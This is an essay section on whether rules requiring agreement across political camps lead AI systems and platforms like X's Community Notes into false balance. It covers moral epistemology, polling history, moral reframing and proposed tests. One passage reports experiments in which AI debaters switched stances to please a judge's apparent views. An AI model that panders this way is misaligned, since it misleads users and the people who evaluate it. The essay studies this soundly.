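Koehler's design could be adapted to test whether training teaches a model false balance. Before and after training, researchers could ask the model some questions on which experts largely agree and some on which they are divided. In the first group, the experts' answers would be unwelcome to the left as often as to the right. People would then read the model's answers and estimate how much the experts agree. If the estimates for the two groups were closer together after training, the model would have learned false balance.

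## Moral questions on which one camp may be right

People can check a claim about an election against the ballots, but they have no similar way to check a moral claim. That makes it harder to tell whether a camp that withholds agreement is resisting the right answer or has good reason to object.

Some moral claims are better supported than others. A well-supported claim fits what the political philosopher John Rawls called considered judgments, which people make when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. It also survives criticism from informed opponents, and any factual claims it depends on are true. The claim that slavery is wrong does well by all three standards. The defense of slavery relied on false beliefs about the people enslaved, and its defenders would hardly have accepted slavery for themselves.

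These standards don't always show which side is right. Informed people have criticized both positions on abortion for decades, and each position still fits some considered judgments better than the other does.

### Disputed facts and disputed values

Some people, more often on the right, support the death penalty because they think it deters murder. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in 2012 that existing studies couldn't show whether it does. Other people, more often on the left, want to close nuclear plants because they think nuclear power is unusually deadly, although coal kills far more people for the same amount of electricity. The evidence doesn't support the factual premise of either argument.

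Correcting a factual premise may not end a moral dispute. Someone can favor execution because they think murderers deserve it, or oppose nuclear power because its waste will burden future generations. One simple check is to ask people whether different facts would change their minds. If so, the dispute is mainly factual, and a rule that withholds a verdict may leave a factual error uncorrected.

People can also share a value and disagree about how to act on it. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020) gives the example of the minimum wage. Two people who both put the poorest first will disagree about raising it if one expects higher pay and the other expects lost jobs. Economists disagree about this too, so neither camp is clearly resisting the evidence.

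### Agreement as evidence of moral truth

One argument for a cross-camp rule is that people with different upbringings, religions and interests tend to make different mistakes, so a moral conclusion they share is more likely to be right. Suppose each camp is right on 70% of moral questions and the two judge independently. When they agree, they will be right 84% of the time.

But rival camps live in the same society and absorb many of the same assumptions. Suppose both camps adopt the prevailing view on half of all questions, and that view is also right 70% of the time. When the camps agree, they are right only 75% of the time. If they always adopt the prevailing view, the figure falls to 70%, and the second camp's agreement adds no evidence.

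The opinions of people in the same camp are not independent either. Joshi cites a survey of 406 people on nine issues, including abortion, guns, immigration and the minimum wage. Political identity correlated with answers on every issue, at between 0.48 and 0.58, and a single underlying factor explained 44% of the variation.

Joshi argues that most of these issues are logically unrelated, which creates a problem for anyone who thinks one camp is right about all of them. The other camp would have to be "anti-reliable", meaning wrong far more often than someone who guessed. People who know no physics give scattered answers to a physics quiz, so a group that kept choosing the wrong answer would need some explanation. Joshi thinks it more likely that neither camp is right about everything, and that loyalty and selective information produce the clusters of opinion. The argument is weaker where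 one principle connects several issues, as religion may connect abortion and same-sex marriage.

A designer who always deferred to one camp would probably adopt many of its mistakes, which is a good reason to consult both. But this doesn't show that the camps are equally likely to be right on a particular question. If one camp is right on six of nine disputed issues and the other on three, a rule that requires both camps to endorse an answer still withholds all nine correct answers.

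#### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have a related debate about how to respond when someone as well placed to judge as you disagrees with you. Thomas Kelly discusses two people who watch a horse race and are each confident that a different horse won. On the equal weight view, which Adam Elga defended in 2007, each should think the other just as likely to be right, so both should suspend judgment. Others hold that whoever weighed the evidence correctly may keep their belief, but this view is little help to a designer who doesn't know which person did so.

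The equal weight view requires you to give equal weight only to the opinion of an epistemic peer, meaning someone you would expect to be right as often as you when the two of you disagree, setting aside your reasoning about the question itself. A split between the camps therefore does not by itself require withholding a verdict. As Joshi explains, a partisan who sets aside her reasoning about one political issue still thinks the other side is wrong about many others. She may therefore not regard its members as peers, in which case their disagreement gives her little reason to change her mind. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, defends equal weight but rejects Elga's way of explaining away apparent counterexamples.

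The designer of a scoring rule has to decide how much weight to give each camp's opinion without assuming that either camp is right. The camps' past accuracy can help with factual questions, but people disagree about the answers a designer would need to measure accuracy on moral questions.

The camps also tend to see different information, and Joshi thinks this explains much of their disagreement. Their agreement is therefore better evidence when both have seen the strongest arguments on each side. Debate could help, since judges from both camps would read the same exchange.

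### Agreement as a source of legitimacy

Rawls offered a reason to value agreement whether or not it leads to the truth. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how people with deeply different religions and philosophies could live under the same laws without some imposing their beliefs on the rest. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same basic political principles for different reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because faith can't be forced, while an atheist might support it because people should run their own lives.

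Rawls also argued that officials should defend their decisions on the most basic political questions with public reasons. These are reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept without sharing the official's religion or philosophy.

On this view, a platform that withholds a verdict on abortion is declining to use its influence over what people read to promote a moral view that many of them reject. It is not claiming that the two positions are equally well supported. Not wanting to promote such a view is a respectable reason for silence, although a platform can also respect disagreement by reporting how the camps split.

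The main objection is that silence has consequences. People remained enslaved, for example, while politicians set aside the question of whether slavery was wrong. The philosopher Michael Sandel made this objection to Rawls using the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted the national government to take no position on that question and to let each territory decide whether to allow slavery. Lincoln replied that this made sense only if slavery was not a serious wrong.

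Rawls could answer that slavery fails his test, because nobody could justify it to the enslaved as free and equal citizens. But this defense doesn't work for a cross-camp rule, because Rawls asked what reasonable citizens could accept, while such a rule counts what members of each camp do accept. The claim that slavery was wrong would have failed a rule that required support from both Northern and Southern voters in 1858, and enslaved people would have had no vote in either camp.

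### Whether the rule favors the status quo

New moral claims often begin with one group's support, so a rule that requires everyone's support may protect existing arrangements. Interracial marriage is a test case with unusually long polling data. In 1958, Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people and 94% disapproved. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans in 1967, when opponents still greatly outnumbered supporters. According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), approval was 20% in 1968, passed 50% in 1997 and reached 94% by 2021.

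In 1958, a cross-camp rule would have endorsed the view that interracial marriage was wrong, which is worse than withholding a verdict. Gallup reports its poll results by race, age and region, not by party. But 94% of all adults were opposed, so at least 76% of any party that included a quarter of the population must have been opposed too.

A simple majority vote would have made the same mistake, so it is fairer to ask how much longer a cross-camp rule would have taken to correct it. The table shows when approval would have come if it had required a majority in every listed group.

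| Groups whose majorities had to approve | Last reported failure | First reported success |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, counted together | Poll before 1997 (48%) | 1997 (64%) |
| White adults and non-white adults | Before 1997 | 1997 |
| Adults in each of four regions | 1991 (33% in the South) | 2002 (59% in the South) |
| Adults under 30 and adults 50 or older | 2002 (44% of the older group) | 2011 (78% of the older group) |

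Counting white and non-white adults separately would have added no delay, because a majority of white adults first approved in the same poll as a majority of the country. Giving older adults a veto would have added at least five years and perhaps as many as 14. The bridging score would have been quicker than the veto, because a statement in the simplified example passed when the midpoint between the camps reached 60%, and the midpoint between the youngest and oldest groups was 65% by 2002. The strength of a cross-camp rule's bias toward the status quo therefore depends on how the designer draws the camps and how much resistance the rule tolerates.

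In 1968, 56% of non-white adults approved of interracial marriage, compared with 17% of white adults. Most white adults did not approve until almost 30 years later. The bans on these marriages had existed to keep non-white people out of white families. A rule that requires both groups' consent also gives the people who suffer an injustice no more say than the people who don't.

#### The problem of hindsight

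Defenders of cross-camp rules can reply that examples like this one are chosen in hindsight, since people forget many of the moral causes that deserved to lose. In the early 20th century, many educated Americans saw the compulsory sterilization of people they called unfit as a humane reform. Catholics were prominent among its opponents, and a rule that gave them a veto would have rightly blocked its endorsement.

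The reply is fair, and one case can't show whether such rules block more good claims than bad ones. A better test would list moral claims that divided Americans in, say, 1960, regardless of how each one later fared. Researchers would still need a way to decide which claims were right. Today's agreement isn't enough, because 94% of Americans disapproved of interracial marriage in 1958 and 94% approved in 2021. The later majority deserves trust because the case for banning such marriages relied on false beliefs about race and didn't survive criticism.

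### Moral reframing

Advocates of an unpopular claim may win over the resisting camp sooner by appealing to its own values, a technique called moral reframing. Feinberg and Willer (2015) tested it in *From Gulf to Bridge*. They drew on research suggesting that liberals put more weight than conservatives on preventing harm and ensuring fairness, while conservatives put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity.

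Few people reframe their arguments to fit their audience's values without prompting. In the first of six studies, 93 liberals wrote arguments to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, with the chance of a $50 bonus for succeeding. Only 9% appealed to a conservative value, while 74% appealed to a liberal one. About a third (34%), some of whom also appealed to liberal values, contradicted a conservative value, for example by telling readers to keep their religion out of the law.

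The studies also covered universal health care, military spending and making English the country's official language. Arguments were typically more persuasive when they appealed to the audience's values rather than the advocate's, apparently because this made the position seem closer to the audience's moral principles.

Other tests have had mixed results. Feinberg and Willer cite a 2013 study in which appeals to loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle, with effects that lasted 14 weeks. They also cite a 2014 study by Day and colleagues in which reframing worked only on conservatives, and not consistently. They suggest that the one-sentence messages in that study may have been too short. *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* extended the research to the 2016 presidential election.

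A cross-camp rule counts endorsements, so a shift in average opinion may not be enough for a statement to pass. In the earlier persuasion example, an argument that raised everyone's confidence by 10 points left only 9% of the resisting camp endorsing the statement. If reframing made that argument 50% stronger, the share would rise to 16%.

Reframing may also make later agreement harder. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 4,756 Americans. Moral arguments persuaded people but also led them to see the issue in more moral terms, which could make them less willing to compromise. Nonmoral arguments also persuaded people, but led them to see the issue in less moral terms.

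Nobody is sure why reframing works. *The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, calls the success of reframing a puzzle if the evidence for moral differences between cultures is weak. Joshi raises the possibility that liberals also respond to loyalty, authority and purity, but that surveys mostly cover what triggers those values in conservatives. If so, reframing may show people how a position connects to values they already hold.

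#### When reframing changes the claim

Reframing an argument can win endorsement for the same claim if it changes only the reasons given and those reasons are true. Feinberg and Willer described same-sex couples to conservatives as proud and patriotic Americans. A conservative persuaded by this description and a liberal persuaded by equal rights can form a small overlapping consensus that the law should let same-sex couples marry.

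The claim changes when the new reason limits what people have agreed to. Someone who thinks patriotic couples deserve to marry hasn't necessarily agreed that unpatriotic couples do. Similarly, a conservative might win liberal support for military spending by arguing that the armed forces help poorer recruits get ahead. Those liberals would then have endorsed spending on training and pay, but perhaps not on a new missile.

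Researchers could check whether the camps agree on a principle by asking both about cases where their reasons lead to different answers. If the camps disagree about the unpatriotic couple, they agree on the law but not on a principle. Agreement on the law may be enough to pass it, but is less useful for training an AI system to give moral advice, because users will ask about cases that the agreed statement doesn't cover.

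*Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, by Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, found in a study of 249 liberals that opposition to using the technique came from concerns about integrity. Training a debater to win both camps' approval wouldn't instill those concerns. The debater might learn to drop whatever part of a moral claim one camp disliked, much as it could learn to hedge on a factual question.

### How AI models handle moral disagreement

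An AI model that gives balanced answers to moral questions may still favor one side when judging other people's arguments. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on ten sets of questions that the researchers considered to have no consensus answer. Each model answered the questions directly, compared an argument for each side, and scored the two arguments separately. In a debate version, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie.

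The table shows how often two of the models gave a neutral answer, a tie or equal scores. The moral dilemmas were 43 short stories that posed questions such as whether to let one patient become paralyzed to save four others from paralysis. The public controversies were 100 questions from a website that presents both sides of political and social issues.

| Model and questions | Answering directly | Comparing arguments | Scoring separately | Judging a debate |
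|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, moral dilemmas | 84% | 39% | 34% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, moral dilemmas | 40% | 3% | 60% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, public controversies | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, public controversies | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |

Both models took sides much more often when they compared arguments or judged debates. One of the exceptions elsewhere was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that became more neutral after debates about everyday moral conflicts. All of these models are now old. The wording of the prompts also mattered. The researchers explicitly offered a neutral option in every role, and in early tests without one, GPT-4o often picked a side even when it answered directly.

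A neutral answer isn't always the best one. The benchmark includes the question of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. Genetic evidence counts against the idea that all humans descend from one recent couple, so treating that version of the story as an open question would be false balance. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about which questions belong in the benchmark, and that a lack of agreement alone doesn't justify a neutral answer.

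The choice of judge affected the number of ties far more than the choice of debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates, whichever models debated, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 62% to 65%. If a developer used AI judges to represent the two camps, how many moral questions got a verdict might depend more on which model judged than on the arguments.

#### Choosing a stance to suit the judge

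A 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues showed that AI debaters tend to defend whatever stance suits the judge's apparent views. The researchers started with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, and kept the 145 on which all four models gave consistent answers when the wording changed. In one case, a model that had put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge inclined toward vigilante justice.

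Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched to the judge's side more often when they expected to argue alone, while the two OpenAI models did so more often when they expected an opponent. So expecting an opponent didn't reliably keep models from abandoning their original view.

The experiment doesn't show whether pandering worked, because the researchers told the actual judge, another AI model, to be objective. That judge seems to have strongly favored certain stances, since in repeated debates on the same question it chose the same stance about 85% of the time, regardless of which models argued.

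The models won more often when arguing for their original views, but GPT-5 usually rated their individual arguments against those views as clearer and more relevant. A developer who rewarded moral arguments for clarity could therefore end up favoring positions the models had initially rejected.

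## Ways to keep the cross-camp check without a veto

The simplest way to weaken a camp's veto is to require less agreement. According to Poynter (2025), the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita recommends that platforms do this to prioritize factual accuracy. In the earlier example of bridging, lowering the cutoff from 0.40 to 0.30 would let through the accurate note about the 2016 vote tallies that Republicans liked and Democrats didn't. But it would also let through the false bribery accusation, because that got the same ratings from the same people.

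To do better, a designer needs some information besides the amount of agreement. Most of the alternatives differ in where that information comes from.

### Checking accuracy before endorsement

A designer could score accuracy and endorsement separately, and use endorsement only to choose among answers that pass the accuracy check. If several accounts of Georgia's recount passed, the two camps' ratings would decide which one to use. The camp that disliked the result could influence the tone and emphasis but couldn't block the answer.

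The accuracy check would also have to test whether an answer addresses the question. "Many voters still have concerns" is accurate, and if it passed, it would probably get a higher endorsement score than a plain statement that Biden won.

X already has a partial version of this design. After fitting its main models, its algorithm fits a separate "diligence" model that scores notes for poor sourcing and factual errors. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) lists this model among the steps of the ranking process. But a note still needs a bridging score above 0.40 to appear, so the diligence model can hold back a badly sourced note but can't make a well-sourced one appear when a camp resists it. The same volunteers who rate helpfulness also judge sourcing and accuracy, and they can call an unwelcome note incorrect as easily as unhelpful.

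The main difficulty is deciding who judges accuracy. Experts can do it on some subjects, as the doctors who checked the vaccine notes did, but they are slow and expensive. An AI model trained on raters' opinions would be cheaper, and probably much worse. Xing and colleagues trained models to predict whether a note had been rated helpful and which reasons raters had given. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one of their better models scored 0.90 for predicting helpfulness, but only 0.35 for predicting whether raters had called the note incorrect and 0.10 for whether they had called its sources irrelevant. Those two complaints were rare in the data, which partly explains the low scores. Still, a developer who used such a model as a reward would reward approval far more reliably than accuracy.

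An AI judge that looked up the evidence itself might do better, but it would matter who ran it. According to DiResta, X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. If X also ran the judge, users would have to trust a company whose owner boosted accounts spreading the Pratt rumor.

### Rewarding changes of mind

Another option is to reward an argument for how much it changes each camp's confidence, regardless of the final level. An accurate answer could then earn credit for raising a hostile camp's confidence from 20% to 35%, even though most of that camp would still reject it.

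This would also discourage hedging, because a vague statement that everyone already accepts doesn't change anyone's mind. The invented figures below show how confident each party is in three statements about the 2016 election before and after hearing an argument for them.

| Statement | Republicans | Democrats | Lower final confidence | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no evidence that Russia altered votes (true) | 80% → 85% | 20% → 35% | 35% | +10 points |
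| Experts continue to study Russia's effect on the election (a hedge) | 75% → 77% | 75% → 77% | 77% | +2 points |
| A leaked audit proves that Russia altered votes (false) | 15% → 30% | 70% → 80% | 30% | +12.5 points |

Scoring the lower final confidence favors the hedge by a wide margin. Scoring the change in confidence favors the truth over the hedge, but it favors the forged audit over both because it measures only how much confidence moves. A persuasive invented audit of Georgia's 2020 count could score well for the same reason.

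A second debater can help by rebutting false arguments. If the rebuttal exposes the audit as a forgery and both camps return to their original confidence, the false argument gets no reward. The COVID-19 experiment suggests that this works fairly well, since far fewer judges abandoned correct answers after debates than after hearing misleading consultants. But a designer would have to measure confidence after the rebuttal, and preferably again some days later.

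Judges could also game this rule by understating their initial confidence when they want an argument to win. Assigning judges at random and recording their views before they learn which statements they will judge would make that harder.

### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

People have less reason to reject a source when they don't yet know whose side it will support. Before an election, a designer could ask judges from both parties what would settle a dispute about the count, such as the county's published results or a hand recount. An answer would then pass if it followed from evidence both camps had accepted. A camp could still reject a source beforehand, but not because of what the source later reported.

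In May 2026, most people in Los Angeles would presumably have agreed that the county's results page was the place to check vote totals. Under this design, a note citing that page in June would have passed even if Pratt's supporters disliked it.

X lets raters praise or criticize a note's sources, but only after they have read the note and know which side it helps, which is too late for this purpose. Kahan and colleagues found that people's values affect what they think experts agree on, which is a reason to ask about sources earlier. Researchers could approximate earlier questioning with X's existing data by finding the sources that both camps praise in notes on nonpolitical subjects, then checking how notes citing those sources fare on political posts.

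The design could also work on some moral questions. Judges could first agree on when the police may clear a protest, and only then learn whether the protesters oppose or support abortion. The rule they chose would apply in either case.

Having the camps agree on sources or tests in advance is least useful for old disputes. Both camps already know what climate scientists say about warming, so a camp that dislikes the conclusion can reject the scientists from the start. It still has a veto, but uses it earlier. Describing how a source gathers evidence without naming the source might help a little. The camps might also accept only tests too weak to settle anything, or reject a test once they learn the result. The evidence for this design is indirect, because the judges in the debate experiments didn't choose sources or tests in advance.

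### Giving more weight to judges with good records

A camp's members aren't equally reliable, and a rule could give more weight to those who have been right more often. Suppose 20 of 100 judges in the resisting camp endorse a true answer. Suppose also that on earlier questions whose answers are now known, those 20 were right 90% of the time and the other 80 were right 60%.

If judges make independent errors, a standard method weights each judge by the logarithm of their odds of being right. The 20 endorsers then get a weight of about 2.2 each, and the others get about 0.4. This raises the camp's weighted endorsement from 20% to 58%, so the true answer passes a majority test within the camp most opposed to it. If the 20 had no better record than the rest, the figure would stay at 20%.

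X keeps records of its raters, but not against known answers. The documentation, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, defines a rater's score as

(*s* − 10*h*) / *t*

where *t* is the number of ratings that count, *s* is how many of them matched the note's eventual status, and *h* is the number of extremely abusive notes the person rated helpful. A rating counts only if the person made it early, before they could have known the verdict, and only if the note eventually got one. People need a score of at least 0.66 for their ratings to count in the second round of scoring.

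Someone who matched 20 of 30 verdicts would score 0.67 and stay in. Voting down an accurate note wouldn't lower the score if the note never got a verdict, so a rater could have voted down all 51 accurate notes about Pratt without penalty. A designer would need X's records most for one-sided questions, but they are least informative about those.

Rewarding people for matching the verdict may also drive away the raters whose views would be most useful. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that after X began tying the right to write notes to a record of matching the verdict, the share of the smaller camp's ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the larger camp's. They propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are once the model has accounted for their viewpoint, so that consistent dissenters keep their influence. This reduced the median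 error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the average error by 6%.

Goyal and colleagues reject giving more weight to raters who are easier to predict, because someone who always votes with their party would then look reliable. Their method subtracts the effect of ideology from each person's ratings, then gives more weight to people whose adjusted ratings track the quality of notes, as estimated from everyone's ratings. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of X's basic model. It was also harder to manipulate in simulated attacks.

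This gain is useful, especially for notes that fail because ratings arrive slowly. But "accuracy" here means agreement with an estimate based on many more ratings, so a mistake that both camps share would count as quality. Goyal and colleagues avoided outside truth labels partly because they expected one or both camps to criticize such labels.

A designer who used questions with known answers would need to balance the topics. If most of the questions were about climate change, Republican judges would look worse than they would on a set that also included nuclear safety. Good judgment on easy questions may not carry over to partisan ones. And a camp might not accept that its 20 dissenters represent it, even if their records were good.

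### Reporting the split

A platform can also keep its test for agreement but show readers the notes that fail it, labeled as disputed. Under posts spreading the Pratt rumor, X could have displayed a note saying that the update gave him 21,870 votes, with a link to the county's results and a sentence saying that raters had disagreed about the note. Readers would have seen the true answer without mistaking the note for a consensus.

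Readers may take the disagreement as a sign that the facts are uncertain, as Koehler's readers did after seeing one comment from each side. A split verdict should therefore begin with the evidence and attribute the disagreement to the raters. Even then, a camp could make a settled claim look doubtful by voting against it. Without any check on accuracy, the design would also publicize false notes that one camp liked.

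In training, the developer should treat a split verdict as a missing label, not as a tie. R Street Institute similarly points out that most AI-written notes never get a final verdict, so the share that X displays may understate their quality.

When a note has no verdict, a developer can treat the label as missing but keep the question and look for another label, such as an expert's judgment or a later official finding. Xing and colleagues instead removed every note without a verdict from their data, which left notes on 104,966 posts. This was reasonable for their purpose, but a model trained on the remaining notes would get few examples of the disputes that deadlock raters.

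If a question gets no verdict and no other label is available, the developer can give extra weight to similar questions that did get one. In the earlier model with one judge from each camp, 90.5% of uncontroversial debates got a verdict but only 23% of one-sided ones did. Counting each decided one-sided debate 4.3 times and each uncontroversial one 1.1 times would restore the original mix, but it would also raise the share of wrong labels from about 4% to about 9%, because agreed verdicts are less reliable on one-sided questions. With 11-judge panels, the developer would have to use about 12 decided debates to represent every 1,000 one-sided ones. Those 12 would probably be atypical, since they would come from the questions that the resisting camp found easiest to accept.

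### Sending deadlocks to fact-checkers

When the crowd can't agree, a platform could ask a professional fact-checker to decide. A correct note would then appear if the fact-checker confirmed it, whichever camp objected. The Center for Countering Digital Hate has argued for something similar. Its researcher Isabel Holmes told CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) that platforms should combine notes with traditional moderation and pay people to do the work.

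Fact-checkers could also review notes that disappear after organized voting. CJR describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a displayed note about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note lost Helpful status about a day later, although the article doesn't establish that the appeal caused this.

#### How notes that cite fact-checkers perform

Volunteers already use fact-checkers' work, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found links to professional fact-checks in only 3.5% of proposed notes. In the United States, notes with these links reached Helpful status 21.3% of the time, compared with 12.0% for notes of all kinds worldwide.

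Maldita found a smaller difference. In its study, X displayed 8.3% of all proposed notes and 12% of those citing a professional fact-check, according to *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025). Poynter reports that X displays up to 15.2% of notes that link to a verification organization. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity that opposes the end of Meta's fact-checking program, says notes with fact-checks also appear sooner.

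This evidence doesn't prove that adding a fact-check would make a note more likely to pass. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims they can clearly refute, and careful writers may be more likely to cite them. The successful notes also won cross-camp agreement in the usual way, so they are evidence that raters often accept fact-checkers as sources, but not that a deadlocked camp would let fact-checkers settle the dispute.

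Right-leaning Americans who cite fact-checkers succeed more often (26.9%) than left-leaning Americans who do (17.6%). A right-leaning writer who cites a fact-checker is usually correcting someone on the left, so right-leaning raters like the correction and left-leaning raters may trust the source. When a left-leaning writer corrects someone on the right, right-leaning raters may dislike both the correction and the source. This explanation fits the numbers, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't test it. If it is right, citing fact-checkers helps least when the right is the camp resisting the correction.

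#### Whether this brings back the distrust

Cross-camp rules became popular partly because many people saw fact-checkers as biased. When Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's partnership with American fact-checkers in January 2025, he called them "too politically biased" and said they had destroyed more trust than they created. Left-leaning contributors write 60.3% of the American notes that cite fact-checkers, which won't reassure conservatives. If fact-checkers had the final say on deadlocked notes, they would be deciding the questions where one camp is most likely to reject their authority.

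This objection is serious, but people don't always ignore sources they distrust. Martel and Rand reported in a 2024 paper, which Xing and colleagues cite, that fact-checkers' warning labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. In the small experiment on homelessness, Reuters checks with explanations also lowered belief in false claims about as much as notes did. The platform could limit the damage by clearly labeling each expert decision, so that Helpful status would still mean both camps had agreed.

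The loss of trust also depends on how expert judgments are used. Readers see who corrected a post, and they may turn against the whole system if most expert corrections go against their side. A developer training an AI system can use fact-checkers' labels without showing them to users, but should still disclose the practice and would still face complaints about the answers.

Capacity may be a bigger obstacle than trust. By March 2025, more than a million notes arguing that a post was misleading had ended without a verdict. Professional fact-checkers could not review nearly that many, so they would have to choose widely viewed posts with specific factual claims. Their numbers may also be shrinking. In a survey by the International Fact-Checking Network that Stewart and colleagues cite, 30% of fact-checking organizations expected to publish less because of Meta's decision, and 8% thought they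 might close.

Professional fact-checkers still catch many false posts that the crowd misses. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. That figure doesn't distinguish posts whose notes were deadlocked from posts for which nobody wrote a note, and sending deadlocks to fact-checkers would help only with the deadlocked notes.

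### A test for false balance

A designer could compare these options on questions with known answers, perhaps 100 where the evidence favors the left and 100 where it favors the right. The designer should use surveys to confirm that one camp resists each answer, then pair each question with one from the other half whose answer meets about as much resistance. The claims that Russia altered votes in 2016 and that fraud decided the 2020 election would make a reasonable pair.

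Each camp would be less likely to dispute the answer key if its own officials had confirmed the answers it dislikes. William Barr did so for Republicans in 2020, and the Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee did so for 2016. These questions would be somewhat easier than typical partisan disputes, because debaters could quote those officials. The developer should also keep the questions out of the training data and the judges' records.

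For each half of the set, the designer would measure verdict accuracy, coverage and hedging separately. An answer would count as a hedge if it avoided a plain conclusion that the evidence supports. Combining the three measures would hide important differences. For example, a rule that answered five questions correctly and ignored the other 95 would have perfect accuracy but only 5 percent coverage. In their simulations, Truong and colleagues similarly keep separate counts of unhelpful notes that the algorithm publishes and helpful notes that it withholds.

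The test also needs 100 settled questions that neither camp resists. The invented hedging rates below show why.

| | Evidence favors the left | Evidence favors the right | Neither camp resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Rule 2 | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Rule 3 | 12% | 12% | 10% |

Rule 1 creates false balance because it hedges six times as often when a camp resists a settled answer. A designer who compared only the first two columns would think the rule was fair, since it treats the two camps identically. Rule 2 creates false balance only when the answer is unwelcome to the left, so it is also politically biased. Rule 3 shows little sign of either problem. With 100 questions in each group, a gap of less than about 14 points could be chance when the rates are near 50%.

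The designer should also include some open questions, where hedging is often the right response. A rule that reduced hedging on every question might just have made the system overconfident.

Outside researchers could run part of this test on X by checking which accurate notes each camp blocked. According to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Meta and TikTok don't publish comparable data on their contributors, so researchers couldn't do the same there.

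An AI developer would run the test before and after training, since the model may already have hedged on these questions. Low coverage alone wouldn't be false balance, because leaving a question unanswered doesn't present the two sides as equal. The rule would have taught the model false balance if it hedged more on the one-sided questions after training, or if its confidence in the correct answers moved toward 50%, without a similar change on the settled questions that neither camp resists.
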